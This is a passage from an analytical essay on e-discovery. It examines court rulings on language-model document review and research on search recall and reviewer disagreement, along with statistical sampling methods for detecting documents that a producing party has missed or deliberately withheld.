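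eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. On culling, she noted that the subscribers had attacked the practice in general without showing that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. They had also raised no concerns about the strings when they received them. If they had shown that the strings were deficient, she wrote, their concern "might be warranted". Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes, at significant cost. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the subscribers to return if they could not agree.

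Judge Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the figures. First, an earlier order that the parties had negotiated required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. She treated aiR as a form of TAR and found that LinkedIn had done more than the order required. Second, she found that the subscribers had not shown a specific deficiency. They pointed only to the size of the set that aiR would review, 204,444 documents, and she held that size alone did not justify discovery on discovery.

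The order applied much the same test to the collection. The subscribers wanted LinkedIn to search the files of an in-house lawyer who had negotiated with business partners, because an executive involved in those talks had left in 2021 and nobody had preserved his files. Judge Beeler refused because LinkedIn was already searching the files of five other business leaders, including two of the executive's supervisors, and she thought it speculative that the lawyer had any unique, non-privileged documents. She also declined to order a search of employees' text messages, which the parties' agreement had excluded unless the subscribers could show good cause.

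WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) calls the decision "welcome guidance" and expects courts to treat generative review as TAR. The ruling gives producing parties good reason to hope so, but it does not bind other judges, and the subscribers' challenge was fairly weak. They never objected to letting a language model make the final decisions, and they offered no evidence of a document that the strings or the model would miss. A party with such evidence might get a different result.

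Minerva26, a legal research service, advises requesting parties to negotiate access at the start because a judge probably won't grant it later. It contrasts Schulte with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the parties agreed to most of what LinkedIn's subscribers had failed to get. A different magistrate judge in the same district approved their agreement a week after Judge Beeler signed her order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the agreement requires logs of successive prompts, a sample of the excluded set at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. Minerva26 adds that, under the agreement, a party that culls by keyword before using a model must compare the results with and without culling and let its opponent sample the excluded documents.

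A search can meet the 3% limit and still miss a large share of the responsive documents. In the earlier example, where the search found 80,000 responsive documents and left out 900,000 documents, the limit would allow 27,000 missed documents, for a recall of about 75%. If responsive documents were rarer and the search had found only 10,000, the same elusion would mean a recall of 27%. Access to the excluded documents is more useful to the requesting party than the limit, because it can see what kinds of documents the search is missing.

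Advice to negotiate early also assumes that the requesting party has something to offer. Two large companies suing each other both have documents to search, so each gains from a rule that exposes the other's method. An employee suing an employer may have only a few hundred emails, in which case the employer gains little from agreeing to a strict protocol, except perhaps avoiding a later fight over its method.

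### Showing a gap without access

ComplexDiscovery points out that the Schulte order requires the requesting party to show a specific gap in the production before it can ask for elusion to be measured, even though only the producing party has the data to measure it. A requesting party that cannot see the excluded documents may therefore be unable to prove that it needs access to them.

Defenders of the rule can argue that the documents a party produces often reveal gaps. ComplexDiscovery itself suggests comparing a production with other sources and looking for missing people and threads. An email reply may quote a message that is absent from the production, or the minutes of a meeting may mention a report that the party has not produced. The requesting party can also question witnesses under oath before trial, although Broadcom learned of Qualcomm's hidden emails only when its lawyer questioned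 a witness at trial.

Checking the production for signs of missing documents works best when a whole source is missing. If a company fails to search one executive's mailbox, that executive's name will probably still appear on messages that other people sent or received. The check works less well when a model wrongly scores documents on a subject as irrelevant. The model is likely to score similar documents alike, so it may exclude the original email, the replies and the attached report together, leaving nothing in the production that refers to any of them.

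The cases only partly support the reply. The plaintiffs in *Winfield* did find evidence of wrong labels, but it came from material the city had disclosed by accident. The IRS followed the reply's recommendation by using keywords to identify particular documents that the model had excluded, but it still lost. Those 765 documents may well have been irrelevant, as Dynamo said, but the IRS could not show otherwise without reading them, and the judge was satisfied with the agreed procedure.

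The other half of the reply is that access costs money and exposes private material. This is a serious objection to handing over thousands of irrelevant documents, as MSL and Dynamo did, but a much weaker one to disclosing the figures that LinkedIn's subscribers wanted. LinkedIn already planned to have people check samples from each of aiR's categories. The sample from the non-responsive category would supply most of the data for an elusion estimate, and sending that estimate to the other side would cost almost nothing and reveal no one's correspondence. The likely drawback is further argument, since a disappointing figure would give the subscribers a reason to demand more.

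The subscribers would not have learned much from the figures alone, however. LinkedIn's own reviewers would have labeled the sample, and the estimate would have covered only the 204,444 documents left after the keyword search. A judge could reasonably require a party to share such figures routinely, since they take little effort to produce, and require specific evidence only when the other side asks to read excluded documents.

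### When an expert does the searching

In November 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut required an environmental group, the Conservation Law Foundation, to reveal prompts it had used to select documents. The group is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven and hired the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes as an expert witness. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". Her research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents and find those she should read.

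Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation in May to disclose the prompts that Oreskes and her team had used in producing her report. He found that the parties' agreement on expert materials did not protect the prompts, as eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* (2026) explains. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. Twigger's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Oliver also held that the prompts formed part of "the basis" for Oreskes's opinions, which Rule 26 requires an expert's report to disclose.

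This is consistent with Schulte because the two searches had different purposes. LinkedIn used a model to decide which documents to give its opponent, and the search itself was not evidence. Oreskes used one to choose what she would read before giving an opinion in court. If the filter left out documents that contradicted her opinion, the opinion could be wrong, so Shell's lawyers had a reason to ask about the filter that bore directly on the case. The result is still odd, because a party can learn how a model chose the documents behind an expert's opinion but may learn very little about how a model chose the documents its opponent produced.

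The foundation has until December 18, 2026 to comply, but it may be unable to comply fully. It told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and Twigger notes that no complete record exists. One advantage of the Cerebras agreement is that the parties must record each version of a prompt as they go, so there should be a log if a court later orders disclosure.

### Merger reviews and the ChatGPT logs

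The US antitrust agencies get more access than most private litigants. When two companies propose a large merger, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department can send them a "second request" for documents, and they may not complete the merger until they have substantially complied and a waiting period has passed. In its model request, the FTC asks a company that plans to use predictive coding to have people who know the subject review the training documents. It asks for statistics on recall, precision (the share of selected documents that are responsive) and confidence. The company must also let FTC staff review statistically significant samples of the documents the algorithm marked non-responsive.

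FTC staff can therefore check the labels on excluded documents without first proving that any are missing. This is partly due to the agency's bargaining position, since a company that wants to close a merger loses money with every month of delay, whereas a defendant in a lawsuit often benefits from delay. Showing irrelevant documents to the agencies also carries less risk, because the law requires them to keep merger filings confidential and they don't compete with the merging companies. These samples would reveal that documents on a subject had been mislabeled, but not that the company had never collected a mailbox.

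In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, private plaintiffs obtained access to a vast number of records that OpenAI considered irrelevant. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT, to see how often it reproduced their work. They first sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

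In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that could identify users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that reproduced none of the publishers' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use, because they showed how people ordinarily used ChatGPT. Judge Stein also held that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He found users' privacy adequately protected by the removal of identifying details, the limited size of the sample, and a court order restricting who could see it.

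If OpenAI's percentage was right, at most 2,000 of the 20 million conversations concerned the publishers' work. Yet the order let the publishers search the whole sample with their own methods, which the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* could never do. OpenAI's view of what was relevant no longer decided what the publishers saw. The approach suited this case because even unrelated conversations counted as evidence, and because removing names and other details made disclosure tolerable. It would be harder to justify for a company's internal emails, because the irrelevant ones may include business plans that remain sensitive even without names.

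Other courts are adopting sampling for similar records. Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* discusses an August 2026 order that set a statistical protocol for producing private subscribers' prompts and the outputs they received. With sampling, the producing party no longer decides which records are relevant, but the requesting party still needs some assurance about how the sample was drawn and whether any records were missing beforehand.

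## Experiments on how much an honest search misses

When a requesting party learns that documents are missing, its opponent can answer that every search misses some. In experiments going back to 1985, searchers with no reason to hide anything missed from about an eighth to four-fifths of the relevant documents. A few hundred documents held back on purpose would be hard to notice among that many honest misses.

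### Lawyers who wanted to find everything

Blair and Maron (1985) reported the best-known experiment in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They used a collection of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers had assembled to defend a large corporate lawsuit, and asked the two principal defense lawyers to search it as they would in the real case. The lawyers were looking for material that would help their own client, so they had no reason to overlook any of it. They said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request.

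The lawyers wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches on an IBM program called STAIRS. The lawyers read the results and asked for as many new searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the collection's documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. Instead, they sampled the parts where they expected to find relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results.

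Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, recall averaged 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst found 2.8%. These figures are upper limits, because the unsampled parts of the collection may have held more relevant documents. On average, 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant. This helps explain the lawyers' confidence, because they saw mostly relevant documents and could not see the ones the searches missed.

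The misses depended on the words people used. To find documents about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with various names. People who criticized the event called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another search, for a system called "trap correction", Blair and Maron found that other documents called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours following these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

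An opponent would probably have most wanted the emails and letters of the people responsible for the accident, and an honest keyword search was especially likely to miss those. This complicates the inference that the judge drew against Apple, whose errors all favored withholding. Apple's reviewers had read the documents in question, but a keyword search may miss damaging documents more often than others without anyone intending it.

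The experiment tested an old method in one lawsuit, but keyword culling, as with LinkedIn's 25 search strings, could fail in the same way.

### Reviewers who disagree

Competent reviewers choose different documents, so having people read every document does not solve the problem. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two teams review documents that a company's lawyers had already reviewed for a Justice Department merger inquiry. Measured against the original decisions, the teams achieved recall of 49% and 54%, and two machine-learning systems achieved 46% and 53%. Roitblat (2020) adds in *FOMO* that the two teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that either had marked responsive.

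Researchers call that last figure the overlap. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and have 50 in common, they have marked 150 different documents, and the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects several such results. Each of the two teams in the 2010 study had an overlap of about 16% with the original reviewers. Pairs of retired analysts in another study overlapped by 30% to 35%. When a state archivist judged the same documents twice, his two sets of decisions overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category. Blair and Maron's lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged documents a second time.

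Recall therefore depends heavily on whose labels count as correct. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, consider 65% recall with 65% precision a good result when an independent expert supplies the labels. One expert would score roughly the same against another's labels. They estimate that a majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on both measures.

Independence matters because reviewers who know how the search classified a document may agree with it for that reason. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. A recall estimate of 80% from reviewers who had seen the search's decisions could be weaker evidence of a thorough search than an estimate of 65% from reviewers who hadn't.

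### From manual review to active learning

The early evidence for technology-assisted review (TAR) came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government program in which research teams search the same collection and the organizers score them against the same labels. In 2009 its Legal Track used 569,034 emails, of which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant to a given topic. The TAR searches that Grossman and Cormack studied found roughly 70% to 87% of the relevant emails, with a precision of roughly 70% to 90%. In 2011 they argued from these results that TAR could be more effective and efficient than having people read everything. Judge Peck relied on studies of this kind when he approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore* in 2012. In 2014 Cormack and Grossman compared training methods, and the results favored their own, continuous active learning (CAL).

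These experiments measure what a method can achieve and don't establish how well a particular company's search performed. Grossman and Cormack make this point and add that losses compound when lawyers combine methods, as happened in *Global Aerospace*. If the keywords catch 70% of the responsive documents, the model finds 80% of those, and the reviewers keep 75% of what the model finds, the whole process has a recall of 42%, even if each step was honest and reasonably competent.

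### Language models

Redgrave, a law firm that specializes in electronic discovery, ran the most informative recent test. In June 2026 it compared Relativity's aiR, the language-model product that LinkedIn used, with a conventional review of 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's decisions and marked 73 as responsive.

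aiR found 87.7% of those documents, with a precision of 28.6%. The conventional review, in which people read documents in an order set by an active-learning model, found 64.4%, with a precision of 39.2%. With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, each recall figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The effort differed far more. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives 18 hours of lawyers' time for aiR and 1,123 hours for the 24 people in the other review.

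Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair. In the conventional review, people had the final say on each document, while aiR's selections went through without a human check. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both, aiR's advantage disappeared:

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
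| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The bottom row makes active learning look better than it is, because it counts all 34,409 documents that the model had shown to reviewers, more than three-quarters of the collection. No company would want to produce that many. A version of CAL that Cormack and Grossman trained on the reviewers' labels for 2,000 documents is a fairer comparison, and it roughly matched aiR.

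Human reviewers caused most of the misses in the conventional review. A recall of 97.2% means that the model found 71 of the 73 responsive documents, but the review produced only 47 of them. So of the 26 missed documents, a person had read and rejected 24, and the model had failed to find the other two.

The review missed more than a third of the responsive documents, but the review team's own check, a standard one, did not detect this. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the check estimated a recall of 100% because it sampled only the documents set aside and took the reviewers' earlier rejections as correct. The mistaken rejections also went back into the model as training data. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the reviewers, whom the company supplied, did not know they were taking part in a study, so they had no apparent reason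 to hide anything.

The expert's labels were also open to doubt. Redgrave later showed him aiR's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had marked responsive, and he changed ten of them to responsive. If he was right the second time, his first reading had found at most 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same as aiR. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether aiR's reasoning could also have led him to change responsive labels to non-responsive, so the ten changes could reflect persuasion as much as correction.

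In an earlier study, Redgrave's lawyers tested aiR on 1,600 emails and other files from a client's closed regulatory matter. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues' *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* issue (2026), reports a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%. An advance excerpt had put recall at 89%. The high precision is partly due to the sample, 35% of which was responsive, against about 7% in the opioid test. aiR missed 90 responsive documents, but it had graded 69 of these as borderline. Counting all borderline documents as responsive would have raised recall to 96.2% and cut precision to 58.4%.

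| Study | Documents | Recall and precision of aiR | Who set the correct labels | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid archive, 2026 | 45,004, with 1,000 sampled for scoring | 87.7% and 28.6% | One expert, who had not seen the results | Redgrave, with Cimplifi supplying the human review |
| Closed client matter, 2026 | 1,600 | 83.9% and 84.7% | Two lawyers who had led the original review | Redgrave, with the client and a vendor |

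Everyone involved has some stake in the results. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the opioid study independent, but Relativity sells aiR and uses the study to promote it. Neither Keeling's summary nor Cimplifi's account says who paid for it. Cormack and Grossman have their own method to defend. Their criticism relies on data that Redgrave gave them, and sharing that data counts in Redgrave's favor.

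The results may not carry over to other lawsuits. The opioid litigation was famous, so the language model may have learned about it in training. Redgrave has also not released its prompts. The study of the client matter used what the researchers understood to be GPT-4o from May 2024, and newer models may well do better. Still, the two tests suggest that a language model with a good prompt can match a competent conventional review with much less labor.

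### Whether the missing documents matter

Roitblat argues that lawyers worry too much about missed documents, because they need the information in the documents, and several documents often contain the same information. He asks how likely a topic is to appear in the missed documents but in none of the documents the search found.

In his main example, a search with a recall of 80% has found 100,000 responsive documents and missed 25,000. Let *p* be the share of responsive documents that deal with a particular topic. If the search finds documents at random, the chance that none of the 100,000 deals with it is

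(1 − *p*)^100,000

Roitblat sets this chance at 5%, which makes *p* about 0.00003, or one responsive document in 33,381. The chance that such a rare topic appears at least once among the 25,000 missed documents is

1 − (1 − *p*)^25,000 ≈ 53%

Multiplying 5% by 53% gives about 2.6%. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, repeats the calculation for lower recall and gets 3.6% at 70% recall and 4.75% at 50%. He concludes that looking for the remaining documents will seldom turn up anything new.

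These figures are less reassuring than they look. Roitblat starts with 5%, which comes from his choice of confidence level, and multiplies it by another probability, so the result can never exceed 5%, even for a search that found almost nothing. A simpler calculation keeps his assumption that misses are random. At 80% recall, a search has a 20% chance of missing a fact recorded in only one document, a 4% chance if two documents record it, and a 0.8% chance if three do. Roitblat is right about subjects that come up repeatedly, but a single email can decide a lawsuit.

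He also tested the idea on 1,676 real social media messages expressing prejudice. He used software to sort them into 100 topics and trained a classifier to find the messages. It missed 318, but those it found covered all 100 topics. The test was easy because even the rarest topic had about four messages. If the classifier missed 19% of messages at random, the chance of missing all four messages on such a topic would be roughly one in 800.

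Roitblat's larger test used almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through to see every category. In 95% of the shuffles, 18.4% of the pages were enough. Because the order was random, this test could not show what happens when a search misses documents systematically.

He did examine one kind of pattern by repeating the test on the messages with a simulation of CAL, which does not pick documents at random. The simulated search again covered all 100 topics. But the simulated reviewers never made a mistake, while real reviewers who misunderstand a subject may reject every document about it. In Redgrave's client matter, aiR struggled with spreadsheets and charts, and it did so badly on one type of industry document that the researchers abandoned that part of the test. If the only evidence of a fact were in documents of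 that type, the search could miss all of it.

Roitblat sees no reason why especially revealing documents should be harder to find than others. But the accident case that Blair and Maron studied suggests one, which is that people who may be to blame choose their words carefully. Roitblat also cites their experiment as a sign that low recall may be good enough, because the lawyers were satisfied with 20% of the relevant documents. But they were satisfied because they believed they had more than 75%, and the true figure astonished them.

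Roitblat's argument fails if someone chooses which documents to leave out. At 80% recall, random misses would almost never remove a topic that appears in 1,000 documents. But a person who wanted to remove it could withhold all 1,000, and in Roitblat's example recall would fall by less than one percentage point. Roitblat accepts that his model still requires a search in good faith. Because the model assumes good faith, a producing party can't use it to prove that its search was made in good faith.

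### What 80% recall can reveal about good faith

Suppose a producing party reports a recall of 80%, based on a random sample of everything it held. If independent experts labeled the sample without knowing what the search had decided, the figure would be strong evidence of a serious effort. It would also mean the party could have withheld no more than a fifth of the responsive documents, allowing for sampling error.

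That fifth could still include every document on the subject the requesting party cares about most. Recall would be the same whether the producing party missed 25,000 documents by accident or chose each one to withhold. If the producing party's own reviewers supplied the labels, the measured recall doesn't even limit the missing share to a fifth, as the perfect score in the opioid test shows.

Low recall would not prove bad faith either. Cimplifi's reviewers had nothing to gain from missing documents, yet their recall was 64%, so a judge who treated anything below 80% as suspicious would have suspected them.

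The kinds of documents missing are better evidence of intent than the number missing. If a search missed 20% of documents at random, it would have about a one in ten million chance of missing all ten documents on some topic. Such a gap needs explaining, but the reason may be innocent, such as an engineer who called the system an "air truck". To find out, someone has to see how the search excluded those ten documents. If a reviewer read and rejected them, a judge can ask the reviewer why. If the keywords or the model excluded them, an expert can check whether the same settings also excluded harmless documents with similar wording.

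## What a random sample of the excluded documents can prove

Reading all 900,000 excluded documents is impractical, but someone can read a random sample of them and estimate how many responsive documents the search missed in total. Lawyers call this an elusion test. The estimate is good if the person who labels the sample is competent and honest, but the test is far less likely to find a few documents that somebody hid on purpose.

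### The elusion test

The sample has to come from the excluded set. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on the selected documents alone cannot put any useful limit on what a search missed. For example, two collections could have identical selected documents even if none of the excluded documents are responsive in one collection and all of them are in the other. No calculation based only on the selected documents could tell these collections apart.

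In the earlier collection of 1,000,000 documents, the search selected 100,000, of which 80,000 were responsive, and excluded 900,000. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 1,500 excluded documents and find 15 responsive ones. Then

elusion ≈ 15 / 1,500 = 1%

missed documents ≈ 1% × 900,000 = 9,000

recall ≈ 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

Another random sample might have contained 10 responsive documents, or 20. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For 15 documents in 1,500, the interval for elusion runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, which means between 5,000 and 14,800 missed documents and recall between 84% and 94%.

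Lawyers often ask for a sample with a margin of error of ±2% at 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack object in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that this is just an obscure way of asking for about 2,400 documents. The margin of two percentage points applies to the whole population sampled, not to recall. In the example, 2% of the excluded set is 18,000 documents, twice the number the search missed.

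Elusion alone can make a useless search look good. Grossman and Cormack point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020) that if 1% of a collection is responsive, a search that finds nothing still has an elusion of only 1%.

Even if a sample contains no responsive documents, many could remain among the excluded documents that weren't sampled. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on elusion, the share of excluded documents that are responsive, is then 3 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 1,500 this is 0.2%, so about 1,800 responsive documents could remain in an excluded set of about 900,000.

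### Who labels the sample

Suppose the producing party's reviewer reads the same 1,500 documents and wrongly marks 12 of the 15 responsive ones as non-responsive. Estimated elusion falls to 0.2% and the estimated number of missed documents to 1,800, while estimated recall rises to 98%. The confidence interval for recall now runs from about 94% to 99.5%, almost entirely above the interval from the correct labels. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for wrong labels, so a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

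Honest disagreement between reviewers can have a similar effect. Grossman and Cormack calculate that a party that produced 70% of the documents its own reviewers considered responsive might have a recall of no more than 49% by an independent reviewer's standard. They suggest having two independent teams label the same sample, a check they say nobody has yet used and one that doubles the labeling. One team's labels serve as the standard, and the other team's score against them shows how well a careful human review would do. If the search scores as well as the second team, it is about as good as having people read everything.

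Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a correction for reviewers who overlook responsive documents. If a reviewer recognizes at least half of them, for example, doubling the upper limit on elusion accounts for the ones missed. This works for a careless reviewer whose error rate is roughly known, but the minimum recognition rate has to hold for every kind of document. A partisan reviewer who always rejects one damaging kind has a minimum of zero, so the correction gives no limit.

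### Finding fifty documents among 900,000

Now suppose that a producing party hides a small number of documents, *r*, in an excluded set of *N*, and that an honest reviewer reads a random sample of *n*. Each hidden document has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample. The chance that at least one does is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

With 50 hidden documents, 900,000 excluded and 1,500 sampled, this is 8%. To raise it to 95%, someone would have to read about 52,000 documents, which would take one lawyer roughly a year at 25 an hour. The fewer documents the party hides, the safer it is:

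| Documents hidden | Chance that a sample of 1,500 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | 233,000 | 59 |
| 50 | 8% | 52,000 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 15% | 27,000 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 81% | 2,700 | 0.2 |

Choosing the documents more cleverly would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any test that can rule out *m* or more missed documents among *N* excluded documents requires reading a number of them proportional to *N*/*m*. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a search that missed 50 documents and a 5% chance of failing one that missed none, it requires reading an average of at least 16,200 of the 900,000 excluded documents when the search missed none. This holds even if the tester chooses each document based on the previous ones and also reads everything the party produced.

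The proof assumes that the hidden documents could be anywhere in the excluded set, so a requesting party with some idea of where to look can use a smaller sample. Suppose it suspects one engineer's emails from 2002, and the excluded set contains 5,000 of them. If 50 of those are hidden documents, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Outside evidence like Broadcom's mailing list can therefore make a small sample worth reading, even when it proves nothing by itself. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show how to combine samples from several groups of documents, such as different periods or ranges of the model's scores, so that a tester can read more where misses are more likely.

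A small chance of detection may be enough to deter hiding if the penalty is large. Let *G* be what the party gains by hiding the documents, *P* the penalty, and *p* the chance of getting caught. A party that gets caught loses the gain and pays the penalty, so hiding pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pP*

If the chance of detection is 8%, the penalty must exceed 11.5 times the gain to deter a party from hiding documents. In Gelbach and Kobayashi's example, thorough discovery would have added $25,000 to the plaintiff's expected award. If a defendant could avoid that by hiding 50 documents, deterrence would require a penalty of more than $287,500, in a lawsuit over $100,000.

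Even this calculation is optimistic, because a party may escape punishment even if the sample includes a document it hid. The sample in this example already contains 15 responsive documents that the search missed. One more would look like another honest miss unless someone noticed what it contained and could show that the omission was deliberate. If only one discovery in four led to a penalty, the chance of punishment would be 2%, and the penalty would have to exceed 49 times the gain. The risk may look worse to the lawyers, who could lose their licenses, while hiding the document mainly benefits the client. But their caution makes no difference if they don't know about the document, as in Qualcomm's case.

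### The Broiler Chicken order

Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's order in the price-fixing litigation against chicken producers, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018), sets out one of the most detailed sampling procedures that a US court has adopted. Maura Grossman, whose research with Cormack is often cited in this field, served as the special master. The procedure begins when a producing party reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, and it applies whether or not the party used technology-assisted review (TAR).

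The party divides its documents into those it identified as responsive, those a person read and rejected, and those the model excluded without anyone reading them. It samples 500 from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third. A party that used only human reviewers has no third group, so it samples 2,500 from the second.

To see how the estimate works, suppose that reviewers in the earlier example read 200,000 documents and rejected half of them. The results might look like this:

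| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 400 | 80,000 |
| Read and rejected | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Excluded by the model | 800,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,000 |

Estimated recall is 80,000 out of 89,000, or 90%. The calculation covers the human review as well as the model, which prevents a party from reporting the model's recall as that of the whole process, as one did in *Global Aerospace*. Sampling the rejected documents separately also exposes reviewers' mistakes, which the review team's own check failed to do in Redgrave's opioid test.

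The party then mixes the 3,000 sampled documents and gives them to an expert, who should be a lawyer familiar with the requests and the issues in the case. The expert labels each one without knowing which group it came from or how anyone labeled it before. This blind labeling keeps the expert from deferring to the earlier decision.

Blind labeling does not make the expert neutral. The producing party chooses the expert, and the order allows it to choose a lawyer who worked on the original review. That lawyer may repeat the mistake that caused the search to miss a type of document. The expert can also tell from reading a document whether it would hurt the client, even without knowing its earlier label.

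After the expert finishes, the requesting party and the special master receive the recall estimate and a table showing the group and new label of every sampled document. They also receive copies of the responsive, non-privileged documents in the sample that the producing party had not already produced or set aside for production. In the example, that would be at most 35 documents. The requesting party sees no additional non-responsive documents, so the producing party loses almost no privacy. But the requesting party can't see the 2,465 sampled documents from the other two groups that the expert called non-responsive. If the expert had wrongly rejected 50 of these, the table would not show it. The plaintiffs in *Winfield*, who received a sample of documents marked non-responsive, could check for this kind of error.

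The two sides next discuss whether the review is substantially complete. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a higher figure does not prove adequacy and a lower one does not disprove it. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents are important and new or repeat what the producing party has already turned over. If a substantial number of important, non-duplicative documents seem to remain, the review continues and the producing party validates it again. The special master settles disagreements, and either side can ask the judge to reconsider. This is sensible because a special master who understands sampling can judge the statistics better than most judges could. However, she receives the same materials as the requesting party, and the order does not have her reread the documents that the expert rejected.

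Missing sources are the largest remaining gap. The order assumes that the collection has already been shown to be complete, and it defines the collection as what remains after keyword culling. Other provisions gave the requesting party some influence over the culling, since it could name people whose email should not be culled by keyword before TAR and could later propose more search terms once. But the validation sample never includes the documents that the keywords removed.

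Grossman and Cormack partly addressed this gap in a model protocol they later adapted from the order. The protocol adds the keyword-culled documents as a fourth group and draws samples of 400, 400, 1,600 and 1,600 documents from the four groups. If a sample of 1,600 contains no responsive documents, they calculate that at most 0.23% of its group is responsive, at 95% confidence. If the keywords removed three million documents, that could still be 6,900 responsive documents. The model protocol also still assumes that the collection is complete.

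Few courts have set specific standards for validating a document review. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues list validation orders from 2015 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 article with three authors from the software company Relativity. In litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, the court required the parties to disclose recall but declined to set a minimum. In litigation over social media addiction, the court required reasonable steps to validate each review without specifying them. Ahmadia and colleagues conclude that federal courts have not ruled on the question often enough, or generally enough, for litigants to know what counts as success.

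### When the search misses a whole subject

A single recall figure can hide a complete failure on one subject, as Qualcomm's production illustrated. Suppose that the 9,000 documents missed in the example include all 1,000 on one subject, and that the model excluded them without anyone reading them. The Broiler Chicken sample of 2,000 would include two or three of them on average. That is too few to estimate recall on the subject, but there is a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one. If the expert labels it responsive, the requesting party receives a copy and can ask what else the search missed on that subject. For a subject with only 50 documents, the chance of drawing at least one falls to about 12%.

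Grossman and Cormack estimate that 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical case are similar to one another and perhaps only marginally important. A small number may be quite different and very important, and Grossman and Cormack consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves these out, whatever its recall. They recommend supplementing the random sample with keyword searches of the excluded set for as many different kinds of responsive document as possible. This works best when someone can anticipate what the missing documents look like. The requesting party often can, because it knows what it is trying to prove, but the producing party or a neutral person would have to run the searches and read the results.

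### Testing until the search passes

Many reviewers stop only when a random sample of the excluded set contains no responsive documents. If it contains any, they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this is misleading because a review that stops at the first good result is more likely to stop when the sample happens to make the search look better than it is.

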